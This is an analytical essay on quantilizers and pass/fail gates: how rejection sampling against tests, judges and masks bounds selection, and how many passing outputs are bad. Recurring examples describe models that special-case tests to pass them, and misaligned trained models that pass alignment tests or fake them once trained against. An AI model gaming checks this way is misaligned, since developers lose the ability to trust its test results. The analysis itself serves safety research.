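A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* asked whether a very capable system could get round a quantilizer by generating thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. This wouldn't work, because a quantilizer uses probabilities under a base distribution that the system can't alter, rather than counting different actions. If there are a thousand versions of the file-deleting program, the bound applies to their combined probability.

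Another commenter there describes how to build a quantilizer from a language model. The developer samples outputs, uses a reward model to estimate the score at a chosen percentile, and then runs rejection sampling with that score as the threshold. This makes the quantilizer a pass/fail check whose pass rate the developer sets by choosing the percentile.

With a test suite, the developer doesn't choose the pass rate, which depends on how good the model is and how hard the tests are. If adding a demanding test lowers the pass rate from 1% to 0.01%, the bound on harm rises from 100 to 10,000 times the base level, even though nobody decided to accept more risk. The developer can regain some control by limiting the number of attempts. A limit of ten attempts keeps the expected harm per request to at most ten times the base level, but at the new pass rate about 99.9% of searches end without a passing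 program.

### Where the guarantee is weak

At a pass rate of one in a million, the factor is a million. Even if the file-deleting program were the only one that ever passed, so that every program the search returned deleted files, the bound would still hold. The bound doesn't limit how often the search returns any kind of output that is at least as common under the base policy as passing outputs are. So a pass/fail check can still apply very strong selection when passing is rare enough, 13.8 nats in this case.

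Reaching that level takes a million draws on average. *Large Language Monkeys* drew 10,000 samples per problem. If only one output in a million passes the check, a search of that length moves the policy by only 0.08 nats, because 99% of such searches find nothing that passes. In practice, the number of attempts limits selection when the check is very hard to pass, and the pass rate limits it when the check is easier.

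The guarantee is also only relative to the base policy. MIRI notes that a quantilizer depends strongly on the choice of base distribution, and the same is true of a gate. If one in 50 of a model's programs deletes files, multiplying that rate by 100 gives a bound above 100%, which rules nothing out. Low rates are hard to measure. A developer who checks 10,000 draws and finds no file-deleting program can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. Multiplying by 100 gives a bound of 3%, which is high for a program that deletes files.

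The bound limits how much more probable an output can become, but not how much less probable, so rejection sampling can still lose benefits. Suppose one program in 50 also closes a security hole in the surrounding code, and the tests reject any change to that code. Rejection sampling never returns such a program, however valuable it is. Carey argues more generally that if a quantilizer's actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden harms, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee.

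Repetition also weakens the bound, and MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers do badly. Suppose an agent's harmful plan needs three steps, each with a base probability of one in 1,000 once the earlier steps have happened. The whole plan then has a probability of one in a billion. A single gate on the complete plan, with a 1% pass rate, could raise this to one in 10 million. Separate gates on each step, with the same pass rate, could raise each step's probability to one in ten and the plan's to one in 1,000. That is a millionfold increase, because the three factors of 100 multiply.

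All of this assumes that the base policy stays the same while the developer selects from it. A commenter on Carey's post asked whether quantilization amounts to pass/fail grading, using the example of teachers paid according to their students' test scores. If pay rises with every point, all the teachers have a reason to teach to the test. With a pass mark, good teachers who expect to clear it anyway can teach properly. The reply was that quantilization fits a different situation, in which a school picks at random among existing teachers whose scores are above a threshold. Those scores contain a fixed amount of what Carey calls counterfeit performance. If teachers know about the threshold, they may change how they teach to reach it, and the argument then no longer limits how much of their performance is counterfeit.

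## How many of the passing outputs are bad

In the running example, 10 of the 100 passing programs are bad, and a longer search doesn't change that share. The share depends only on the base rate of bad outputs (b), the false-pass rate (f) and the true-pass rate (t).

A draw is bad and passes with probability b · f. It is good and passes with probability (1 − b) · t. There is no other way to pass, so

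bad share = b · f / ( b · f + (1 − b) · t ).

For the test suite, the fraction of all outputs that are bad and pass is b · f = 0.99 × 0.00101, or about 0.001. The fraction that are good and pass is (1 − b) · t = 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009. Bad outputs are therefore 0.001 / 0.010, or 10%, of the outputs that pass.

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts because a passing output is a draw from the same distribution, the policy conditioned on passing, however many attempts it took.

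### What one pass can tell a developer

The formula is easier to use with odds. If 99% of a model's programs are bad, the odds of a bad one are 99 to 1. Dividing the chance of a bad pass by the chance of a good pass gives

odds of bad after passing = odds of bad before × f/t.

In the running example, f/t is 1/891. Multiplying 99 by 1/891 gives 1/9, or one bad program for every nine good ones.

Passing once therefore shifts the log odds of correctness by log(t/f), here 6.8 nats or 9.8 bits, and further sampling doesn't shift them more. This shift can exceed the selection ceiling of 4.6 nats because the ceiling limits only how much *more* probable outputs become, and the odds also rise when bad outputs become less probable. Here correct programs as a group became 90 times as probable (from 1% to 90%) and bad ones 9.9 times less probable (from 99% to 10%), so the odds rose by a factor of 90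 × 9.9 = 891, which is 6.8 nats.

To bring the bad share down to 1% from a base rate of 99%, a gate needs t/f to be 99 × 99, or 9,801. That is about 13.3 bits, 3.5 more than this test suite supplies. Nearly all of the improvement would have to come from f. If the tests passed every correct program instead of 90% of them, the bad share would only fall from 10% to 9.1%, whereas halving f would bring it down to 5.3%. (With a graded score, a developer can often lower f by raising the pass mark, usually at some cost in t.)

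The share of passing outputs that are bad depends as much on the model as on the tests. The next table keeps t and f at their values in the running example and changes only how often the model is right.

| Correct programs in the base policy | Bad share after passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 92% |

The same test suite is nearly perfect for one model and almost worthless for another. In practice, f would probably change too, since models can special-case tests at different rates.

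### Whole trained models as the samples

The formula also works when the samples are whole trained models instead of texts, as in one argument from AI safety. In that argument, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended, but 90% of the ideas produce a misaligned one. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it only at the end of training, and starts again with another idea if the model fails.

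The odds that a model is misaligned start at 9 to 1. Misaligned models pass 10% of the time and aligned models 90%, so passing divides those odds by 9 and makes them even. Half of the models that pass are therefore misaligned. The overall pass rate is 18%, so the developer trains between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

The comparison is with adding the test to training, as a penalty for failing it. If small changes to the weights of any misaligned model that fails the test would produce a misaligned model that passes, as the argument assumes, training would probably make those changes and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model would pass, but only about 10% would be aligned. The 10% figure is a guess about how training behaves, while the 50% follows from the assumptions.

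Real developers use the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, so they don't choose among models purely by resampling. According to the argument, their process is still closer to resampling than to training on the test.

Aligned models may be much rarer than one in ten, and real tests may be much worse. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, the odds of misalignment fall from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and only about 2% of the passing models are aligned. Even then, a developer who detects misalignment isn't limited to halting development or training against the detector. They can also discard the model and try a different idea, though the value of doing so depends on b, f and t.

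A published response accepts the formula but points out that the choice of training method affects both the odds before the test and the ratio f/t. For example, training on the test might make it useless, because every model then passes, but also raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developer would then get an aligned model 60% of the time with only one training run, compared with 50% from resampling. If the share rose only to 30%, resampling would be better.

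The response suggests how such a rise might happen. A weak model may be unable to fake the test early in training, so the penalty could shape its values, and those values might persist as it becomes more capable. A badly chosen test could have the opposite effect. If it penalises models for confessing mistakes, a mostly aligned model that honestly confesses a few does worse than a misaligned model that never admits any.

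Neither side has measurements, so the response shows only that there is no general rule that the test should be kept out of training. Its most practical suggestion is to use a good test on disposable training runs to find and drop bad ideas. If the remaining ideas worked half the time, the same test would then raise the aligned share from 50% to 90%.

### How many bits a fallible filter can supply

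An older dispute is about plans instead of models. The forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagines a researcher who asks an "oracle" (an AI that only writes plans) how to cure cancer. The researcher intends to read each plan and reject any that would harm people. The post objects that the researcher may not recognise a harmful plan, and may have to read an enormous number of plans before reaching a good one.

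In the discussion that followed, one commenter asked why it should matter whether good plans make up 1% of the total or 0.00000001%. Finding one in a hundred takes about 7 bits of selection and finding one in 10 billion takes about 33, and he didn't see that as a difference in kind. He argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones could use an optimiser to search for plans they judge to be good.

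Another commenter replied that each judgement might take 10 hours of careful thought. Evaluating 100 million plans would then take about 100,000 years, and selecting one plan in 10 billion would take about 11 million. The first commenter suggested training a network to imitate the human judgements, then using it to train the planner. They also suggested asking people which of two plans is closer to a good one, so that even a failed plan provides information. The second commenter thought this changed the problem, and doubted that rankings would supply 33 bits at 10 hours per judgement.

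A third objection is about errors rather than time. If the filter approves one harmful plan in a million, and there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, the approved plans contain 10,000 good ones for each harmful one. If there are instead 10^50 harmful plans for each good one, the approved plans contain 10^44 harmful ones for each good one. Both results follow from the odds form with t = 1.

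The reply was that this reasoning would limit any filter to a fixed number of bits, such as 7 for one that approves a harmful plan once in 128 times, yet people get far more than 7 bits in practice by double-checking and combining sources of information. The objector answered that such checks aren't independent, and that harder problems would need more checks and more kinds of check.

A single fixed filter does have a limit, log(t/f). If one plan in 10 billion is good, a 7-bit filter would still approve about 78 million harmful plans for each good one. The two sides disagree about whether developers can keep lowering f as the task gets harder, which can't be settled from the formula. The optimistic side also relied on more than resampling. It guessed that a real task would need between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, and no one could draw 2^1,000 plans. A search on that scale needs feedback about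 which failures are nearly right, and a pass/fail verdict doesn't provide it.

### Many prompts at once

Across a collection of prompts, making more attempts per prompt can greatly raise the share of passing outputs that are bad, because it changes which prompts end up with a passing output. It doesn't change that share for any single prompt.

If a gate has t = 1 and f = 1%, the bad share is 1% on easy prompts, where half of the model's outputs are correct, and 91% on hard prompts, where 0.1% are correct. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, samples each one up to a fixed number of times, and keeps the first output that passes.

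| Attempts allowed per prompt | Easy prompts with a pass | Hard prompts with a pass | Bad share of everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 67% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 46% |

With 1,000 prompts of each kind, a limit of ten attempts per prompt yields 999 correct outputs and 105 bad ones. Removing the limit adds 82 correct outputs and 814 bad ones. The check is as accurate as before, but nearly all the easy prompts have a passing output by the tenth attempt, so almost all later attempts are on prompts where most passing outputs are bad.

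When the developer doesn't know which prompts are hard, the number of failures before a pass is therefore useful evidence of whether the passing output is bad. In this mix, an output that passes on the first attempt is bad 2.9% of the time. An output that passes on the tenth attempt, after nine failures, is bad 83% of the time, because its prompt is probably hard. If the developer already knew the kind of prompt, the number of failures would add no information.

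The same effect weakens the case for resampling trained models. The 50% figure assumed that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, but the ideas may succeed or fail together, because alignment might be easy enough that most of them work or so hard that none do. In an extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first training run is then aligned with probability 50%. If the first run fails and the second passes, the probability is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until something passes will end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

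### Measuring the effect in mathematics

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for mathematical reasoning. The training method it studies needs two solutions to each problem, one that passes an automatic check and one that fails. A problem on which the first 15 attempts all fail can enter the training data only if the developer allows a sixteenth.

They use the same bad-share formula with t = 1, and note that a single problem's bad share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, N. They then assume that every success rate is equally likely beforehand, and prove that the expected bad share is higher for problems whose first pass comes on a later attempt. When the proof compares two problems, the one that took longer to pass is more likely to have a low success rate, and a lower success rate means a higher bad share.

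Under these assumptions the expected bad share works out to

N · f / (1 + N · f).

If 1% of bad outputs pass the check (f = 1%), the chance that a passing output is bad is 2% when the first pass comes on the second attempt, 9% on the tenth and 50% on the hundredth. It approaches 100% as the number of attempts, N, grows. These percentages are lower than those for the mix of easy and hard prompts because treating all solve rates as equally likely includes many problems of medium difficulty.

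Rao and colleagues also had people and two language models recheck solutions that had passed. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail.

| Who rechecked the solutions | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% bad | 35% bad | 49% bad |
| DS-R1-Qwen-32B | 11.8% bad | 18.4% bad | 24.4% bad |
| Qwen2.5-72B-IT | 6.7% bad | 9.5% bad | 12.6% bad |

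The bad share rises with the number of attempts in every row, as the analysis predicts. By a rough calculation, the formula fits the human figures if f is between 15% and 19%. That is high for an answer checker, perhaps because a checker that compares only final answers can't detect solutions with a correct answer and broken logic, which Rao and colleagues call lucky guesses. These count as bad outputs for a developer who wants to teach a model to reason, but not for someone who only wants the answer. The language models found less than half as many bad solutions as the human experts in the first column and at most half as many in the last, so a developer who relied on them would underestimate the problem.

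In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". On those problems, except where 0 was the correct answer, the checker passes only wrong solutions, so every passing output is bad, even with one attempt per problem. More attempts made the model more likely to give the false answer, which they report happened for 4.3% of samples with two attempts per problem and 28.1% with sixteen.

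The extra attempts still had some value. After four rounds of training on the corrupted data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.1% on the benchmarks when the data came from sixteen attempts and 12.7% when it came from two. The sixteen-attempt data was worse, but it included about four times as many training pairs. With clean reference answers, the model scored lower with data from sixteen attempts (20.7%) than with data from two (21.7%).

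### Measuring the effect in code

Stroebl and colleagues measured what share of passing programs were wrong. HumanEval and MBPP are two sets of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. They used the original tests as the pass/fail check and treated a program as correct if it also passed the extended ones. One incorrect program that passed was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, but it also rounded every number down to an integer. The original tests missed this because they contained only integers.

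The study sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models ranging from small ones such as CodeGen and Cohere's Command Light to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were bad. This relationship was close to linear and held across model families. The share also varied greatly by task. More than a tenth of the passing programs were bad on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks the study kept and on 128 of 321 MBPP tasks.

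This limits how accurate a weaker model can be. With unlimited attempts, its accuracy on a task is 100% minus its bad share. If a stronger model is right more often than that on a single attempt, the weaker model can't match it with any number of attempts. In the running example the limit is 90%, so a model that writes a correct program 91% of the time would be more accurate than rejection sampling, however many attempts the weaker model made. Stroebl and colleagues found several models whose limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on one attempt.

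Those models and their ranking are now old. The inequality doesn't depend on them, but it does require that both models are filtered by the same check and that the weaker model has no better tests available. People also wrote the test suites in the experiment. Tests written by a language model may have different errors, including rejecting correct programs. The experiment excluded that kind of error by dropping the tasks where it appeared.

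The share of passing outputs that were bad also rose with the number of attempts, because most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. To model this, Stroebl and colleagues used measurements from Llama 3.1 8B. The model is right 87% of the time on the 58% of tasks they call easy, and 13% of the time on the other 42%. They set t to 1 and f to 25%.

By these figures, 3.6% of passing programs are bad on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. With one attempt per task, 16% of all passing programs are bad, rising to 28% with unlimited attempts. The increase is smaller than in the invented mix of prompts because the hard tasks here are much less hard.

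Whether another attempt is worth making depends on how much harm a bad program does. Suppose a correct program has value 1, a bad one has value −c, an unanswered task has value 0, and computing is free. Using the same figures, a first attempt is worthwhile on average if c is below about 5. A second attempt, on the tasks where the first failed, is worthwhile only if c is below 1.4, and a third only if c is below 0.7. By the third attempt, most of the remaining tasks are hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be bad than good.

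Their experiments with real samples support this. When the harm from a bad program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. When the harm was set high enough, it was best to make no attempts. The share of passing programs that were bad rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

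### What the benchmark audits measured

HumanEval's tasks are single functions. SWE-bench Verified is closer to real work. It has 500 problems taken from software projects, and each project's tests decide whether a model's change passes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working programs.

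The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Tests that reject correct programs are one reason a model fails, so this selection finds more faulty tests than a random sample would. About 82 problems were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rate for the full benchmark is higher if any of the other 362 are faulty.

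The selection also makes overly lenient tests harder to find. If a test suite accepts wrong programs, a model may pass it every time, and the problem never reaches the auditors. The audit therefore provides evidence about low true-pass rates but little about false-pass rates.

A low true-pass rate can raise the share of passing outputs that are bad. If the tests in the running example demanded one particular implementation, so that t fell from 90% to 10%, the bad share of passing programs would rise from 10% to 50%. The pass rate would also fall, from 1% to 0.2%. The search would then take five times as many draws and apply 6.2 nats of selection instead of 4.6, even though more of the programs it returned would be bad.

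OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, which its designers intended as an improvement on SWE-bench Verified. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks. Overly strict tests were again among the main faults. The 30% is a share of the whole public set, so it isn't comparable with the 59.4%. The 16% is a closer comparison, though it is a minimum.

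Neither percentage is a false-pass rate, so a developer can't put either into the bad-share formula. A developer can estimate the bad share directly by checking a random sample of *passing* outputs with a better method, as Rao and colleagues did with human experts and Stroebl and colleagues did with extra tests.

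## Random errors, several checks, and retries that use feedback

The results so far assume that the gate gives an output the same verdict every time, that the gate doesn't change during the search, and that each attempt is drawn independently from one base policy. Real searches often break at least one of these assumptions. A judge may give different verdicts on the same output, a developer may drop a faulty test halfway through, and a code agent usually reads the error message before trying again.

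### Random errors

Suppose output y passes a check with probability a(y), independently each time. The pass rate p is then the average of a(y) over the base policy π, and the search returns y with probability π(y) · a(y) / p. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that uses this effect deliberately, accepting each output with probability proportional to a chosen weight. The accepted outputs then follow the base policy reweighted by that weight.

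Each output's probability changes by a factor of a(y)/p, so

KL = −log p + average of log a(y),

where the average runs over the outputs that the search returns. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so −log p is now only an upper bound. The KL divergence reaches it only if every output that can pass always does, as with a deterministic gate. The limit on rare outputs still holds, because a(y)/p is at most 1/p.

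A gate that passes each output on a fair coin flip has a pass rate of 1/2, so −log p is 0.69 nats. But log a(y) is −0.69 for every output, so the two terms cancel. The search takes two draws on average, and its outputs have the same distribution as the base policy's.

In the running example, suppose that every correct program passes with probability 0.9 and every bad one with probability 0.00101. The pass rate is still 1% and the bad share is still 10%, but the divergence is

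4.605 + 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.00101 = 4.605 − 0.095 − 0.690 = 3.82 nats.

With the deterministic test suite, a(y) is 1 for every program the search returns, so the calculation is

4.605 + 0.9 × log 1 + 0.1 × log 1 = 4.61 nats.

The deterministic suite always passes the same 10 of the 9,900 bad programs and the same 90 of the 100 correct ones. Picking out those particular programs accounts for the extra 0.78 nats but doesn't make the results more likely to be correct.

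A developer can tighten the upper bound by checking the passing outputs a second time. If a fraction r of them pass again, the divergence is at most log(r/p), because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. With random errors in the running example, about 81% would pass again, which gives a bound of 4.39 nats. For the coin, r is 1/2 and the bound is zero, which equals the actual divergence.

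Some judges are quite random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better response in each of 29 pairs of similar quality, and repeated the question 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict. One model never changed its verdict on 8 of the pairs and the other never did on 10, while the rate for the least stable pair was 56%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so some of the changes may reflect a preference for one position rather than chance.

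### Checking the same output twice

If errors are random and independent, a developer can remove most bad outputs by requiring each output to pass twice. Each pass multiplies the odds of a bad output by f/t, so two passes multiply them by its square:

99 × (1/891)² = 1/8,019.

The odds fall from one bad program for every 9 good ones to one bad program for about every 8,000 good ones. The search takes 123 draws on average instead of 100, and the divergence from the base policy rises from 3.82 to 4.60 nats.

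If the errors are systematic, the second check repeats the first verdict and the bad share stays at 10%. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of answer checkers found one that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. Running it again on the same answer would give the same wrong verdict. Systematic false passes can also make reinforcement learning stall or collapse, according to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026).

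Consistent verdicts are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's writing. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own earlier verdicts, yet their choice between two responses depended heavily on which came first. An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders would pick the first response half the time. Qwen's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points.

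Most checks probably make both kinds of error. Suppose that 5 of the 10 false passes in the running example come from programs that always pass, and the other 5 are random errors spread over the remaining bad programs. Suppose also that correct programs fail at random 10% of the time.

| Passes required | Bad share, all errors random | Bad share, half the false passes systematic | Bad share, all errors systematic |
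|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 3 | under 0.0001% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 10 | close to zero | 12.5% | 10% |

In the mixed case, the second check removes nearly all the random false passes. Each further check rejects another tenth of the correct programs but none of the five bad ones that always pass, so the share of bad programs among those that pass rises and is higher with ten checks than with one.

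Developers often take a majority vote instead of requiring every check to pass. Voting pushes each output's chance of passing towards 0 or 1. An output that passes 70% of single checks passes a majority vote of nine about 90% of the time, whether it is good or bad. Iyengar proves that voting raises the share of accepted outputs that are bad on a task exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of bad outputs by a larger factor than that of good ones.

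He tested this with eight judge models, choosing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using the majority vote of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and the extra calls changed the final success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the model had 64 attempts.

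### Judges that share mistakes

Using different judges may not prevent repeated errors, because different judges can make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when judges choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

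One way to express this is as an effective number of independent judges. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ).

By this formula, the three frontier judges count as 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and counts as 3.5. The formula describes how much the judges' average error rate varies from sample to sample, but it doesn't predict how accurate their votes are. The three frontier judges reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven that counts as 3.8.

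When errors are rare, even a weak correlation undoes most of the benefit of a second judge. If two judges have the same false-pass rate f and their mistakes on bad outputs have correlation ρ, they both pass a bad output with probability

f² + ρ · f · (1 − f).

With f at 0.1%, f² is one in a million, so the second term dominates unless ρ is tiny. Suppose the developer in the running example requires passes from two such judges, each with the test suite's error rates. The bad share would be 0.01% if their errors were independent, 0.9% with a correlation of 0.07 (the average that Hossain and colleagues found between frontier and open-weight judges), and 6% with a correlation of 0.56. These figures are rough because the judges in that study compared pairs of responses and made mistakes far more often than once in a thousand.

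*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures more directly how reliable unanimous verdicts are. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. When they all gave the same label, it was correct 90.9% of the time, so a developer who kept only unanimous verdicts would have kept about one wrong label in eleven. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges of the same accuracy would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time. A third of the items came from those that people disagreed about most, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion.

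### Adding or changing gates

If an output must pass several deterministic gates, they act as a single gate, and the amount of selection is −log of the probability of passing all of them. Adding a gate either lowers that probability, which raises the selection ceiling, or leaves both unchanged.

Suppose a second test suite in the running example passes 81 of the 90 correct programs that passed the first suite, but only 1 of the 10 that special-case the tests. Then 82 in 10,000 programs pass both suites. The ceiling rises from 4.61 to 4.80 nats, and the bad share falls from 10% to 1.2%. A second suite that passed half of each group would raise the ceiling further, to 5.30 nats, but leave the bad share at 10%.

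The amounts of selection applied by two checks add up only if passing one makes an output no more or less likely to pass the other. Two copies of the same test suite apply no more selection than one. If two checks each pass half of all outputs, the share that passes both can be anywhere from zero to a half, so a developer has to measure it.

The ceiling also changes if the developer replaces the gate during the search. Suppose the developer drops a test after 100 failures, and the looser suite passes 2% of programs, 95 correct and 105 bad in every 10,000. About 63% of searches end under the first suite and 37% under the second. The returned programs come from a mixture of two conditioned policies, and the mixture's divergence from the base policy is at most the weighted average of the two policies' own divergences, 4.35 nats. The bad share rises to about 26%, because more than half of the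 programs found under the looser suite are bad. A program found late in the search can therefore be worse than one found early, even with the same prompt.

### Gates at each step

Some developers check a long task at every step and redraw only the step that failed. The costs of these gates add up. If each of ten steps has a pass rate of 1/2, the total is 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats, and every path that survives is 1,024 times as probable as before. (If the pass rate depends on the earlier steps, the cost is the sum of −log of each step's pass rate, averaged over the paths that the search returns.)

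Redrawing steps takes far less computing than redrawing whole attempts. The ten steps need about 20 step draws in total, whereas a single gate on the finished task with the same overall pass rate would need 1,024 complete attempts on average. When one strict gate covers the whole output, the number of attempts a developer can run limits selection. That limit matters much less with stepwise gates. For example, a hundred steps, each with a pass rate of 1/2, apply 69 nats of selection after about 200 step draws.

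Small errors in the step checks also accumulate. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes a string of letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the goal is to sample strings without a c. The step check should accept a and b equally often but slightly favours a. If it favours a by 10%, then a makes up 52.4% of the letters instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, the excess of a's is about half the usual random variation, so it is hard to notice. In a string of 10,000, it is nearly five times the usual variation, so the samples are easy to tell apart from the intended ones. Rohatgi and colleagues address this with an algorithm that sometimes erases steps it has already accepted.

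### Blocking invalid tokens

Blocking rule-breaking tokens as a model writes, often called *masking*, is a stepwise gate with one token per step. Its results can differ from those of rejecting whole outputs. Alpay and Senturk (2026) show how in *Attention Meets Reachability*, using a model that writes only the letters a and b and a rule that allows only two texts, "a" and "ba".

The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time. After an initial `a`, it stops 10% of the time and otherwise writes another `a`, which breaks the rule. After an initial `b`, it writes `a` only 1% of the time, and then stops.

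| Output | Base policy | Rejecting whole outputs | Masking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.060 | 0.9375 | 0.60 |
| "ba" | 0.004 | 0.0625 | 0.40 |
| Anything else | 0.936 | 0 | 0 |
| KL from the base policy | 0 | 2.75 nats | 3.22 nats |

Masking allows both first letters, because either can still lead to a valid text, and then forces the rest. It doesn't account for a text starting with b being only a tenth as likely to end up valid as one starting with a. As a result, "ba" becomes 100 times as probable as under the base policy. Rejection sampling makes both valid texts 1/p, or 15.6, times as probable, so the guarantee that no output gains more than a factor of 1/p doesn't hold for masking.

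A developer can calculate how much masking changes the model's distribution while the model writes. At each step, the mask divides the probability of every allowed token by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens. The sum of −log Z over a text's steps, averaged over the texts the masked model writes, is the divergence of the masked distribution from the original. In the example, Z is 1 at the first step and then 0.1 or 0.01, so the divergence is 0.6 × 2.30 + 0.4 × 4.61 = 3.22 nats. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, calls this kind of divergence a "projection tax" and uses it to bound how much masking can change a model's average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and invalid texts score 0, the change is at most the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats can change the average by at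 most 0.1, while one above 2 nats gives no useful bound.

To match rejection sampling, masking would also have to weight each token by the chance that the text ends up valid. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 1,000 unrestricted texts per grammar to estimate that chance. Averaged over the grammars tested, this cut the divergence from the true conditioned policy to between a fifth and a quarter of its level under masking alone, and it took at most 25% longer.

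### Retries that read the failure message

When a model reads its failed program and the error message before trying again, the second attempt is no longer a draw from the base policy, because the prompt has changed. The same is true if the model is shown its earlier failures without error messages.

Let π′ be the model's distribution after it has read one particular failure, and p′ the pass rate of its retries. The retries that pass differ from the original base policy by

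KL = −log p′ + average of log( π′(y) / π(y) ),

where the average runs over the passing retries. The first term is the gate's cost measured from the new policy. The second has no ceiling that depends on the gate. If half the retries pass, the first term is only 0.69 nats. But if the passing retries are typically a million times as probable with the message as without it, the second term adds 13.8 nats. The total is 14.5 nats after only a few attempts, far above the 4.61-nat ceiling for independent draws in the running example.

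When retries use feedback, a rare output's probability can also rise by more than a factor of 1/p. A file-deleting program that the base policy writes once in a million draws could be common among the retries if something in the feedback message makes the model more likely to write it. A small number of attempts is therefore no longer evidence of little selection.

Feedback can raise or lower the bad share, because it can change the base rate of bad outputs, the true-pass rate and the false-pass rate. Suppose that after reading the message the model writes a correct program 40% of the time instead of 1%, and that t stays at 90%. If f also stays at 0.1%, the bad share of passing retries falls from 10% to about 0.2%. But the message also gives the model information about the check, so its remaining bad programs may be closer to passing than before. If f rises to 6.7%, the bad share is back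 at 10%, and if f rises to 10%, the bad share is 14%. The pass rate is higher on retries in all three cases, so the developer can't tell them apart from the pass rate and has to check a sample of the passing retries by some other method, separately from the passing first attempts.

A code agent may run tests and read their output many times before it submits a change. If every attempt starts from the same files and prompt, with no record of earlier attempts, the whole attempt is one draw from the base policy, including any feedback the agent read along the way. The final check then has its usual limit on how much selection it can apply, and the share of bad outputs among those that pass stays constant across attempts. That share may be high if the agent has already revised its program against the same tests.

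## What changes when a graded score is added

A developer who wants fast programs can use running time as a graded score, collecting several programs that pass the test suite and keeping the fastest. In the running example, this could make the results much worse. Suppose a program that special-cases the tests always runs faster than a correct one, because it only looks up stored answers. The fastest of m passing programs is then correct only if all m are correct, which has probability 0.9^m, so the bad share is 1 − 0.9^m.

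If correct programs were instead always faster than bad ones, the fastest of the m would be bad only if all m were bad, so the bad share would be 0.1^m.

| Passing programs compared, m | Average draws | Bad share if special-cased programs are fastest | Bad share if correct programs are fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 200 | 19% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
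| 44 | 4,400 | 99% | close to zero |

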